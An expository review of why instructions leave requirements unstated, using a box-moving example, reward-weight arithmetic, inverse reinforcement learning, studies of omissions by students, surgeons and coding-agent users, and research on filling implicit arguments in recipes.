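# What people leave unstated when they instruct agents, and what can be inferred from it

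## Instructions, goals and the reasons for silence

An instruction almost never states everything the person giving it wants. Someone who asks a neighbour to water the plants does not mention locking the door afterwards or say which plant to water first. The neighbour fills in the rest, mostly without noticing. Philosophers and linguists study how listeners do this. Lawyers and economists find the same gaps in contracts, software engineers in customers' requests, and AI researchers in the goals they set for machines.

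The *instructor* is the person who gives an instruction, and the *agent* is the person or machine that carries it out. Suppose an instructor says, "Take these boxes to the spare room," an example used throughout. There are six boxes, and a vase stands in the hallway. Overnight a burst pipe flooded the floor of the spare room, which the instructor has not yet discovered. The instructor tells the agent nothing about the order of the boxes, the vase or the flood. The instructor has no preference about the order, firmly wants the vase to stay intact, and would withdraw the instruction on learning of the flood.

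The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If the most effective path runs through a vase, the robot will probably knock it over. They argued that an objective that covers only one aspect of the surroundings implicitly expresses indifference to all the others. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out a socket or damaging the walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for such problems, also lists scratching furniture and jostling people.

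### Features, weights and rewards

A *feature* is any property of an outcome or an action that the instructor may care about, such as price, speed or damage. A *reward function* is a rule that turns the features into a single score, higher for outcomes that the instructor wants more. Its usual form is a weighted sum:

R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + w3·f3 + ...

Each f is the amount of one feature. Each w is that feature's *weight*, which is positive if the instructor wants more of the feature, negative if they want less, and zero if it makes no difference to them. For the boxes, the sum might have five terms, with invented numbers.

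| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| f1: boxes that reach the spare room | +10 |
| f2: vases broken | −50 |
| f3: minutes taken | −1 |
| f4: whether the largest box goes first | 0 |
| f5: boxes standing in water | −20 |

Without the flood, carrying all six boxes carefully round the vase takes 12 minutes and scores 60 − 12 = 48. A short cut takes 9 minutes but breaks the vase, so it scores 60 − 50 − 9 = 1. An agent that counts only boxes and minutes scores the careful route at 48 and the short cut at 51, so it would break the vase to save three minutes. With the flood included, the careful route scores 60 − 12 − 120 = −72, and leaving the boxes where they are, which scores 0, is much better than following the instruction.

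Leaving a feature out of this calculation has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, which is the complaint about implicit indifference stated formally.

Researchers use the same kind of sum for real choices. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes flights by eight features, including carrier and price. In its booking game, the customer received eight weights, and the assistant had to infer the customer's preferences without seeing them. This approach is limited because somebody has to supply the list of features, and an agent whose list leaves out water cannot consider whether the instructor minds it.

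### Learning the weights

An agent seldom sees the weights. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring them from a person's observed behaviour or, in the definition Arora and Doshi (2018) give in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from either that or a policy (a rule for choosing actions). Researchers commonly assume, as Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) do in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, that people choose almost at random when their options are about equally good and nearly always choose the best one when it is much better. In a single choice, this makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β·R), where R is the option's reward and β sets how reliably the person picks the best one.

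Suppose β is 0.1 and the agent has watched the instructor carry things down the hallway before, always by the careful route. With the weights above, the careful route scores 48 and the other route scores 1, so an instructor with those weights takes the careful route about 99% of the time. If the instructor doesn't mind broken vases, the scores are 48 and 51, and the instructor takes the careful route about 43% of the time. Each careful trip therefore multiplies the odds that the instructor minds about the vase by roughly 2.3, and three careful trips multiply them by more than 12.

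The inference always leaves some uncertainty. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy: a large set of reward functions will make the same behaviour optimal. Doubling every weight, for instance, does not change the best choice. And if the careful route runs along a rug, the same trips also support the theory that the instructor likes rugs. Shah and colleagues had a similar result. Their algorithm correctly inferred, from the state in which a simulated householder had left a room, that she disliked broken vases. It also put a small positive weight on standing on carpets, because paths to the door usually crossed one.

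Much of the research on language reduces the problem to a *contextual bandit*, a single-step choice problem. The agent sees a situation, picks one option and collects the reward, and its pick doesn't affect which situation comes next. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the standard examples of choosing an advertisement for a web page and choosing a treatment for a patient. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses a forager who must pick one mushroom from a patch. Researchers use this simplification so that they can study how an agent learns what is valuable without also studying how it plans a long series of moves. The box job is a contextual bandit if each complete route counts as one option.

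### Five reasons for saying nothing

Researchers in several fields have listed reasons why people leave things out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched economists' explanations for gaps in contracts to gaps in the reward functions of AI systems. The explanations are that the parties cannot think of everything, that thinking and drafting take effort, that some conditions cannot be described or checked, and that some parties keep quiet to gain an advantage. In *Unknown knowns* (2011), a panel summary on software requirements, Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh distinguish customers who withhold knowledge on purpose, those who do not realise its value, those who cannot articulate it, and those who do not know they have it.

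The five reasons below draw on both lists but are sorted by what the silence implies about a feature's weight. They leave out deliberate concealment, since an instructor who wants the boxes moved gains nothing by deliberately not mentioning the vase. Effort has no separate entry because it works through the other reasons. People save effort by not mentioning what they think is unimportant, obvious or unlikely.

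The simplest reason for silence is *indifference*. The order of the boxes has a weight of zero, so there is nothing to say about it. Many features of any job are like this. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil past a stove and a person. They also placed a sponge, a banana, a soup can and a sugar box in the scene, all with a true weight of zero.

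The vase has the largest weight in the table, and the instructor leaves it out because the requirement seems too obvious to state. It is a *taken-for-granted constraint*. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a paper on robots and household preferences, says that speakers "omit what shared context can recover". *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* (Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, 2013) points out that this habit saves a good deal of tedium, provided that both sides understand the unstated parts in the same way. Shah and colleagues suggest that even a careful instructor forgets such requirements because the world already satisfies them. The vase is already intact, so nothing about it prompts a warning. Digital tasks have taken-for-granted constraints too. In an example from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a user who asks an assistant to delete old documents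 to free up space does not mean active projects or files that have no backup.

Sometimes the instructor cares about a feature, but it *does not distinguish the options*. Say the instructor hates to see heavy boxes stacked on light ones, and today all six weigh the same. Every way of stacking them then scores the same on that feature, so mentioning it would change nothing. Lin and colleagues observe that people talk to a booking system mainly to get a task done and do not state all their preferences. In their example, a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. The customer may still prefer cheap flights, other things being equal. In this case price did differ between the flights, but the airline outweighed it, and the customer still did not mention price.

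The flood is an *unanticipated contingency*. The instructor cares a lot about wet boxes, at −20 each, but assumed there would be none. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but the parties did not intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. An instructor may never have thought of burst pipes, or may know about them but not about this one. Either way, the instructor never considered whether to mention the water, so the omission is no evidence of how much the water matters.

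Finally, the instructor may know something *only as a skill*. One of the boxes has a weak bottom, and the instructor has carried it before and knows how to hold it, but could not explain how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* describes how people who have mastered a skill no longer need to rehearse the lessons behind it.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how laboratories in the West failed for about twenty years to match a Moscow group's measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing. Part of the skill was in greasing the thread that held the crystal. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. The Russians had published that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important, but there are no words for the exact amount. A group in Glasgow got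 its first high reading in June 1999, after a Moscow physicist had come to work beside them.

### One silence, different responses

What the agent ought to do depends on which of these reasons is at work.

| Why the instructor said nothing | In the example | Sensible behaviour now | Sensible assumption next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Order of the boxes | Whatever is quickest, without asking | Order still does not matter |
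| Taken for granted | The vase | Walk round it, without asking | The same goes for other breakable things |
| Does not distinguish today's options | Heavy boxes on light ones | Stack them in any way | Unknown; ask once the weights differ |
| Not thought of or not known | The flooded room | Keep the boxes dry and report the flood | The old instruction may no longer hold |
| Known only as a skill | Grip on the weak box | Ask for a demonstration | Copy the grip |

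An agent can read too little or too much into silence, and both mistakes cause problems. If it takes every silence for indifference, it will break the vase and set the boxes down in the water. An agent that suspects a hidden requirement behind every silence will ask so many questions, such as which box to carry first, that the instructor would rather do the job alone.

Merker and colleagues have expressed part of this distinction mathematically. Their robot starts from a person's demonstrations and sorts the features into well taught, underspecified (relevant, but poorly taught) and irrelevant. Its starting belief about an irrelevant feature's weight is a narrow bell curve around zero. For an underspecified feature the belief is flat, so strong liking, strong dislike and indifference are equally plausible at first. Both beliefs average zero, but the robot asks only about the underspecified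 features, by showing the person pairs of movements that differ in them and asking which is better. In simulation this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. The sorting, however, relies on demonstrations and on a language model's estimate of what is relevant to the task, and an agent that has heard one sentence about boxes has no demonstrations. Neither curve would suit the vase either, because the best guess about its weight before any teaching is a large negative number.

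Current AI agents often get this wrong. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, each in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools), on 48 computer tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints had been blurred or removed. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, it fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. An instructor who checked only whether the task was finished would have noticed almost no change. Part of the drop in compliance doesn't reflect poor judgement by the agents, because the scoring included constraints that the task no longer mentioned, and some of these are hard to guess.

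Sirdeshmukh and Wetter wanted unstated requirements that an agent could guess, so they wrote 205 scenarios, based on the actions available on a phone, in which an agent could discover the requirement by looking around. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios. That score is low partly because the final set kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

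An agent trying to tell the five reasons apart can find some of the evidence in the wording. A speaker who could easily have mentioned something and did not has made a choice, and both the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims and later probabilistic models of speakers can be used to draw conclusions from such choices. The rest of the evidence lies outside the sentence, in the instructor's past conduct, the state of the house, what people generally want, and the answers to the agent's questions. The wording cannot help with the flood, because the instructor did not know about it when choosing the words.

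## What people leave out when they give instructions

Researchers can count the gaps in an instruction by comparing it with a list of everything a complete instruction would contain. They can also give the instruction to someone and see whether that person can do the job, or follow a long working session and note which requirements the instructor adds later. These methods give different counts because the list includes items that any reader would supply without thinking, while a trial run reveals only the gaps that made a reader fail.

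### Branches nobody writes down

In *Natural language programming*, Miller (1981) wanted to know how far people could program computers in ordinary English. Miller asked 14 college students who were not familiar with computers to imagine that they were clerks in a company's personnel office, which kept one file on pay, one on personal details and one on jobs. Managers had sent the office six requests, each of which a programmer might handle with a short program. For each request, the students typed a step-by-step procedure for someone else to follow, such as a new clerk.

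Miller stressed to the students that they should give detail, particularly about the basis for decisions, and required at least five steps. Almost all of them were still reluctant, and remarked that the problems were straightforward and needed little explanation. Miller then counted the necessary actions they had omitted.

| Request | Files needed | Actions omitted (all 14 students) |
|---|---|---|
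| List photographers rated superior | 1 | 1 |
| List people over 50 who earn more than $8 an hour | 2 | 1 |
| List people aged 64 or more with at least 20 years' experience | 2 | 13 |
| List technicians on $6 an hour or more, and also unmarried people on less than $6 | 3 | 54 |
| List the wages due for the last pay period | 1 | 17 |
| Enter a new employee's details | 3 | 16 |

Students omitted an average of nearly four actions each in the fourth request. Many of these were moves between files. The pay file listed people by name and the job file listed them by number, so a clerk had to look up each person's number in the personal file, a step students often skipped. When describing how to calculate wages, some left out finding the hourly rate or even multiplying it by the hours worked. Miller suggested that they saw working out someone's pay as a single action that did not need to be broken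 down. It was less clear whether students who omitted a lot had a full solution in mind and expressed it badly, or had never worked one out.

The students also left out whole types of instruction. They often wrote what to do if a record met some test, but none of the 84 procedures included an instruction for when it didn't. None included a check for exceptional cases, such as a missing record. Instructions about which step to go to next made up at most 9% of the students' actions, compared with 22% of the commands in a sample of programs by Stanford students.

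Human readers hardly need to be told what to do when a condition isn't met. Miller showed about two dozen people with no programming training a fragment of a procedure in which a clerk was to see whether a person was over 50 and then write down the name. Asked what they would do about someone who was not over 50, almost all replied that of course they would go on to the next person. They said anyone would do this in that kind of situation, though they did not exactly claim that the text implied it. Miller compared the fragment to the directions on a shampoo bottle, which end with "repeat" and so would go on forever if taken literally.

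*Walk the Talk* (MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers, 2006) measured how much a reader has to add to route directions. The researchers collected 786 sets of directions from six people who had explored three virtual indoor environments. Another 36 people followed the directions, reaching the right place on 69% of trials, and rated their quality. The researchers also built a program, MARCO, that follows directions and infers actions that the text leaves out. Someone told to turn left at the chair, for example, must first walk to the chair. MARCO succeeded on 61% of trials with this inference, and on 28% when it carried out only the stated actions. It needed the inference to follow poor directions, but also to follow many that people had rated highly.

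### Where the 70% figure comes from

Experts have a reputation for leaving out a great deal. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* (Yates, Feldon and Clark, 2011), a workshop announcement, says they leave out about 70% of the decisions they make in a complex task. Other writers have repeated the figure as 70% of all the information a novice needs, which is a much broader claim. The best-known measurements behind the figure come from surgery.

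*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview methods for finding out what experts know. An analyst takes the expert through a task, sometimes using a recording of it, and asks what the expert was looking for and deciding at each point. Researchers can then compare this account with what experts say unaided.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt, a temporary tube, in the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, five did so with instruments and visual aids, and one, chosen at random, had a full cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons who worked from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. On a separate measure, the full interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than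 the descriptions from memory. Only one surgeon had that interview, so the difference could be partly due to the surgeon.

In an earlier experiment, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to junior doctors who watched. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. They later interviewed the same surgeons and used the interviews to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, such as whether the bowel was clean enough and how hard one could push without causing harm.

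| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps mentioned | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps with an explanation of how to do them | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decisions mentioned | 43% | 25% | 38% |

All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers.

The results were similar in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), in which three experts taught how to perform a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to let a patient breathe. On average, they omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

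Across the three procedures, surgeons left out between 57% and 75% of the decisions and roughly half of the steps. These figures are fairly consistent, but they come from about 15 surgeons, and the cricothyrotomy list had only five decisions. Sullivan and colleagues could find no agreed standard for a colonoscopy, so their list depended on their own experts and a single analyst. If they had divided the procedure into smaller parts, the percentage would have been different. There is little reason to expect similar percentages in everyday requests, such as asking a neighbour to move some boxes.

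Still, the missing material seems worth having. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues tested trainees on a cricothyrotomy with a 19-point checklist. Trainees whose course drew on the fuller interviews averaged 17.75 points, while the others averaged 15.14.

### When the reader has only the words

The experiments in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) used 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test of general reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. One participant, the describer, saw the pairs and explained the rule in words. Another, the builder, saw only the explanation and a new grid, and had to produce the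 right result.

The researchers analysed the work of 323 people, who earned a small bonus for each success. Describers filled in a form that asked what the builder should expect to see, how large the result should be and what the builder should do. They also had to solve the puzzle themselves before the researchers would pass on their explanation, and they managed this about 75% of the time. Builders were right about 50% of the time, but some of their failures were their own mistakes rather than the result of bad explanations. Several people could try to explain the same puzzle, and 354 of the 400 puzzles had at least one explanation that a stranger had used successfully.

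Acquaviva and colleagues then labelled 532 phrases from the successful explanations. Direct commands were about as common as *framing*, which tells the reader what is relevant, and *validation*, which lets the reader check the result. In the boxes example, "you should end up with six of them against the far wall" would be validation. Describers also restated procedures in different words, apparently because they expected the first version to be ambiguous.

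Miller's students, who wrote for an imaginary clerk, included no checks for exceptional cases. The puzzle describers wrote for a real reader, were offered a bonus, and were asked on a form what the reader should expect. Any of these could explain why they wrote more than bare commands. The researchers labelled only the successful explanations, so the unsuccessful ones may have contained just as many checks.

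The reader can also be a language model. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) investigated why beginners have trouble getting such models to write programs. They may use the wrong technical terms or leave out information the model needs. The data were 1,749 prompts written by 80 students who had taken one programming course. For each task, a student saw a few inputs with their correct outputs and described what the program should do. The model received the description and the first line of the program, but not the examples.

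One task was to work out a grocery bill. In the first example, the goods cost $14.43, the tax was 7%, and the correct answer was 15.44. One student described the arithmetic correctly, but 14.43 × 1.07 is 15.4401, so the program failed the test. It passed after the student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, which a shop assistant would not need to be told.

Experienced teachers broke each task into *clues*, pieces of information about what the program should do, and recorded which clues each prompt contained. A student's last prompt for a task succeeded 86% of the time when it had all the clues and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. The 40% overstates how well incomplete prompts work, because some of them included the expected answers, and in others the missing clue could be inferred from the program's name.

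Better vocabulary made little difference. The researchers made 65 substitutions, replacing technical terms in the prompts with other words that students use, and ran the edited prompts through two newer models. Some bad terms did harm, such as "print" where the program should return a value, but replacing non-standard terms with standard ones produced no reliable gains. Yet students often tried to fix a failing prompt by rewording it. Some got stuck in loops, where an edited prompt produced a wrong result they had already seen. These students eventually solved the task 30% of the time, compared with 72% for students who avoided such loops. About 90% of the edits in the loops involved missing clues, but three quarters of the edits only reworked clues already there.

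This is good evidence that missing information matters more than wording, with two reservations. The teachers chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, so some link between clues and success was built in. The students were also writing in early 2023 for code-davinci-002, an old OpenAI model, and a newer model might well round a grocery bill without being told to.

### Requirements that turn up later

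Unlike the students in these experiments, programmers at work often don't have a fixed task. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 records of real sessions with AI coding agents. The developers worked on public projects and chose to share their logs, so they are early adopters and may not be typical. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects the details. Others were "vague requesters", who leave decisions to the agent, or "mind changers", who redirect the work partway through.

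An agent can fail at something the user clearly asked for, so a correction does not prove that the first instruction was incomplete. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for omissions directly, as groundwork for a benchmark called TiGanEval. Human annotators read 100 randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions, with about 17 user turns each. They marked the first instruction as incomplete if an important requirement about scope, implementation, verification or delivery appeared only in a later message. The first instruction was incomplete in 56% of the sessions.

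For those sessions, the annotators set aside messages such as "continue" and "yes". For each requirement the user had added, they judged whether the agent could reasonably have inferred it beforehand, and decided that it could in 52.49% of cases.

In the main text, Liu and colleagues describe these requirements as ones that an agent could have inferred from the project itself. The appendix shows that the annotators used a more generous test, counting anything the agent could have inferred from the session up to that point, including errors and results from its own work. For example, if a new program crashes on an empty file and the user then writes, "It should handle empty files," the annotators could count that requirement as inferable even if nothing in the project pointed to it at the start. The share of missing requirements that an agent could have worked out on reading the first message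 is therefore probably lower than 52%.

The 56% also depends on hindsight. It includes requirements that users thought of only after seeing results, which are unanticipated contingencies rather than things they failed to mention. It excludes requirements that nobody noticed during the session. And when a user gives up after one message, the instruction looks complete because no later message adds to it.

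### Why people leave things out

The surgical researchers attribute these omissions to *automatic skill*. With years of practice, the steps of a task blend together and run without conscious attention, so the expert can no longer list them. This plausibly explains why good teachers, told to be thorough, still omitted more than half of the decisions. In the cricothyrotomy interviews, the experts described 44% of the steps when they spoke freely and 66% once the interviewer probed, so they evidently knew steps they had not thought to mention. Outside surgery, *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010) had researchers explain how they were solving problems while they designed simulated experiments and analysed the data. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, and inaccurate statements were more frequent where the thinking was more abstract.

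One weakness of this evidence is that almost anyone says more when an interviewer keeps asking questions. A stronger test would compare surgeons with less practised colleagues who know the same procedure, to see whether omissions grow with skill. Miller's students also omitted steps, although they had no special skill as filing clerks. They may, however, have been practised enough at simple arithmetic to treat "work out the wages" as one action.

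People also find it hard to imagine a listener who knows less than they do. Psychologists call this the *curse of knowledge*. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis, 2023) reports four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers. People's own knowledge consistently distorts such estimates. The paper also cites 1999 work by Pamela Hinds, in which experts underestimated how long novices would take to do a task.

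These experiments measured predictions, and nobody in them wrote instructions, so they don't directly show that people who overestimate a listener's knowledge give shorter instructions with more gaps. That is still a reasonable inference. The students with the grocery bill may also have overestimated what the model knew, since they could see the correct answers and had to remember that the model could not.

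People often leave things out because it is efficient. Someone who says "turn left at the chair" expects the listener to know that they have to walk there. The colonoscopy list starts with getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, and a surgeon might reasonably assume that a doctor in the second year of training knows about both. Sullivan and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking for a complete description, once during the procedure and again afterwards. This makes it less likely, but still possible, that the surgeons left out the missing decisions deliberately for efficiency.

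The practical way to tell an efficient omission from an error is to see what the intended reader does. Miller's readers knew at once what to do about people under 50, so the missing "otherwise" was harmless, though a computer of the time would have needed it. The missing sentence about rounding was an error because the model didn't round. Nobody has run this test on the surgeons' descriptions, so a figure such as 70% counts useful brevity and dangerous gaps together.

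### What is missing most often

The studies agree most closely about decisions. Surgeons omitted a larger share of decisions than of steps. Miller's students had no trouble writing conditions, such as telling the clerk to list employees over 50, but they never wrote what to do when a condition wasn't met.

Miller observed that people giving ordinary instructions also tend to state the main action first and the qualifications afterward. In an example Miller made up, someone packing Christmas decorations is first told to put large red ones in boxes of twelve, and is told only in the last line to leave out broken ones. A packer who starts after the first line may have to unpack some boxes to remove broken decorations.

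There is less evidence about exceptions, and it comes mainly from Miller's 14 students, none of whom wrote a check for exceptional cases. The students also rarely stated explicitly when to stop, but the puzzle describers used phrases such as "keep going until", perhaps because their readers could not ask questions.

Prohibitions such as "don't knock over the vase" may well be among the things people omit most, but none of these researchers counted them separately, so there is no rate to report. The researchers' lists consist mostly of things to do, things to decide and facts about the task, and people following directions through a virtual building or colouring in a grid have little they could damage. The closest item to a prohibition is the colonoscopy decision about how hard to push.

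## Missing words in recipes and other procedures

The recipe instruction "bake for 30 minutes" leaves out what to bake. Linguists call the participants in an action, such as the cook, the food and the oven, its *arguments*. A participant that the sentence leaves out is an *implicit argument*. This is a much smaller gap than a missing decision or warning. People usually fill it without noticing, but computers have had more trouble doing so.

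Much of the research uses recipes, because they are full of such gaps and huge numbers of them are available online. *Deconstructing Recipes*, from the MUHAI research project on how readers follow recipes, reports that recipes never mention the cook and often leave out the ingredients and what the cook makes from them.

### A recipe with the gaps filled in

*Recipe Instruction Semantics Corpus (RISeC)* (Jiang, Zaporojets and colleagues, 2020) presents 260 recipes in which annotators marked the missing items. One recipe has three steps: preheat the oven to 350°F; combine soup mix, artichoke hearts, cheese and crab meat in a casserole; bake for 30 minutes and serve immediately.

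| Action | What the recipe states | What the cook fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Preheat | The oven, 350°F | Nothing |
| Combine | Four ingredients, in a casserole | Something to stir with |
| Bake | 30 minutes | The crab mixture, in its casserole; the oven from the first step |
| Serve | Immediately | The baked crab; plates; people to eat it |

The annotators supplied "the crab mixture" and "the baked crab", and readers can fill in the rest using common sense. The crab mixture is an intermediate product that did not exist until the second step and becomes the baked crab after half an hour in the oven, so a reader has to keep track of what exists at each point. The reader can find the food by looking back one step, but has to look back two steps to find the oven.

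### Specific gaps and open gaps

*Refining Implicit Argument Annotation for UCCA* (Cui and Hershcovich, 2020) describes how FrameNet, a database of word meanings, developed the linguist Charles Fillmore's distinction between two kinds of omission. An omission is *definite* if it refers to a specific thing that the text has mentioned or the context makes clear, and *indefinite* if the thing is left open. FrameNet also has a category for omissions that a grammatical construction allows, such as the missing "you" in a command.

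In ordinary conversation, a friend can say "I've eaten" without the listener needing to know what the food was, but a friend who says "I've found out" expects the listener to know what there was to find out.

In the crab recipe, the missing object of "bake" is definite, so a cook who bakes the wrong thing has made a mistake. The spoon is open, so the cook can choose one. An open gap doesn't prove that the instructor is indifferent, since someone with a non-stick pan would object to a metal spoon. Some omissions fall between definite and open. In an example from Cui and Hershcovich, a person who says "I'll drive an hour" clearly means in some kind of vehicle, but the listener can't tell which.

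Writers of English normally can't drop a definite object. "She took the fish out of the bag and put in the fridge" sounds wrong, but "put in the fridge" is fine in a recipe. Cui and Hershcovich cite 2010 work by Josef Ruppenhofer and Laura Michaelis, who linked such omissions to particular kinds of text, including instructions, product labels, diaries and match reports. "Keep out of reach of children" makes sense on a bottle because readers know that a label is about the product it's on.

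Japanese allows these omissions in any kind of text. *To Drop or Not to Drop?* (Ishizuki, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that writers had omitted about 37% of subjects, objects and indirect objects in a sample of Japanese books. The researchers put the missing words back and asked five native speakers which words to drop. The judges had to consider first whether a reader could still identify the person or thing without the words. Across 2,373 cases, their combined judgement matched the writer's choice 97% of the time. The researchers had trained the judges beforehand and showed them the writer's version after each answer, which may have raised the agreement. Even so, writers and readers seem to share a rule about what is safe to leave out, and that rule lets readers recover the missing words.

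### Taking the result of the last action

The simplest way for a computer to fill a gap is to assume the missing thing is whatever the last action produced. Dufour-Lussier, Le Ber and colleagues (2013) built this rule into a program for analysing recipes, which they describe in *Automatic Case Acquisition From Texts for Process-Oriented Case-Based Reasoning*.

The program keeps a list of the foods available at each point, starting with the ingredients. Every action takes its inputs off the list and puts its results on. For an action that combines things, the update is:

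new list = (old list − inputs) + mixture

Other actions update the list differently. Separating an egg puts two items on it, and removing garlic from oil leaves the oil without the garlic.

The program also has to detect that something is missing, so it has a pattern for each verb that lists what the verb requires. "Add" requires a thing to add and something to add it to. "Add milk" leaves out the second, so the program fills it in with the result of the last action. About 130 such patterns were enough for cooking.

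Applied to the crab recipe, the rule works like this:

1. The list starts as soup mix, artichoke hearts, cheese and crab meat.
2. "Combine" replaces all four with the crab mixture.
3. "Bake" has no object, so the program takes the crab mixture and replaces it with the baked crab.
4. "Serve" has no object either, so the program takes the baked crab.

The rule can also work in harder cases. In a pasta recipe that Dufour-Lussier and colleagues use, the cook browns garlic in olive oil, discards the garlic and is then told to "add the vegetables". The last result is the oil, which is where the vegetables should go. But the rule would fail if a recipe said, "Fry the onions. Meanwhile, boil the pasta. Stir until golden." The last result is the pasta, but a cook would stir the onions because boiled pasta doesn't turn golden.

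Dufour-Lussier and colleagues tested their program on 15 recipes. They scored how well it found the actions and the first use of each ingredient, so the test doesn't show how often the rule itself is right.

### Learning what usually goes with what

A program that knows about onions and pasta could do better. In *Mise en Place*, Kiddon, Ponnuraj and colleagues (2015) had a program learn such knowledge from more than 2,000 unlabelled recipes. The program turns each recipe into an *action graph*, a diagram whose links show where the participants in each action come from.

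The program first splits the text into actions. It gives an empty object to any verb that lacks one, and gives every verb an empty slot for a phrase like "in the oven". It then links the result of each action to the next action, much as the simple rule would. Next, it tries changing the links, such as by swapping two, and keeps whichever change makes the whole graph most probable. When no change helps, it moves on to the next recipe.

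The probability has two parts:

P(C, R) = P(C) × P(R | C)

C is the set of links and R is the text of the recipe. P(C) measures how plausible the links are without considering the text. It is lower, for instance, if two later actions use the same mixture, since the first would normally use it up. P(R | C) measures how well the text fits the links. For example, "dressing" is a more likely name for oil and vinegar than for chicken and noodles.

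The program starts with only rough estimates of these probabilities. It draws a graph for every recipe, uses the graphs to improve the estimates, and then draws the graphs again. In this way it learned that baking happens in ovens and that "add" usually involves two foods, although more than 74% of the sentences with "add" mentioned only one.

In one of the recipes, for meatloaf, the cook preheats the oven, mixes beef with other ingredients, presses the mixture into a pan and lays bacon on top. The next instruction, "bake for 1 hour", omits what to bake and where. In the correct graph, the missing object is the mixture with the bacon, and the missing place is the oven from the first step.

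Kiddon and colleagues compared the program's links with human ones in 100 recipes. They used the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of the program's links that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct links that the program finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program's precision was 68.7% and its recall 65.0%, for an F1 score of 66.8 out of 100. It scored 58.8 at linking each action to the next. When the text was already correctly split into actions, these two scores rose to 80.0 and 72.0.

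The simple method does well because 82% of the links went to the next action in a smaller set of recipes checked by the researchers. The scores also cover phrases such as "the wet mixture", where the recipe mentions the food and the program only has to identify it. When a food is missing, the program nearly always chooses the result of the previous action, as the simple method does. The program's advantage over the simple method therefore probably comes mostly from named mixtures and from places.

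### Noticing a gap and filling it

Jiang and colleagues tested separately whether a model can detect missing words and whether it can fill them in. Their collection of recipes marks 1,526 verbs with something missing and gives at least two possible fillers for each, one short and one more detailed. A model trained on half of the recipes detected which verbs had a gap with an F1 score of about 90. A second model, which had to write the missing words, largely failed and often repeated the same answers, such as "mixture" or "chicken". The researchers attributed this to the small number of examples.

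*What does it take to bake a cake?* (Fang, Baldwin and Verspoor, 2022) introduces RecipeRef, a set of 80 recipes that links the names of foods to the ingredients they cover. RecipeRef doesn't mark missing objects, but it shows what a reader has to know after filling one in. In one recipe, "the biscuits" are plain at first, but by the end the same words refer to biscuits baked with sauce, oregano, pepperoni and cheese. A cook checking the dish for dairy would need to know that. The best model's F1 score was only 27.9, even on a simplified version of the task that ignored whether ingredients had changed state.

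### Text and video together

Someone watching a cooking video can see what goes into the bowl. In *Predicting Implicit Arguments in Procedural Video Instructions*, Batra, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing the video also helps AI models. Their dataset, Implicit-VidSRL, contains 231 cooking videos with written steps. For each action, a model receives the verb and has to list the foods, but not the tools, that belong under "what" and "where/with".

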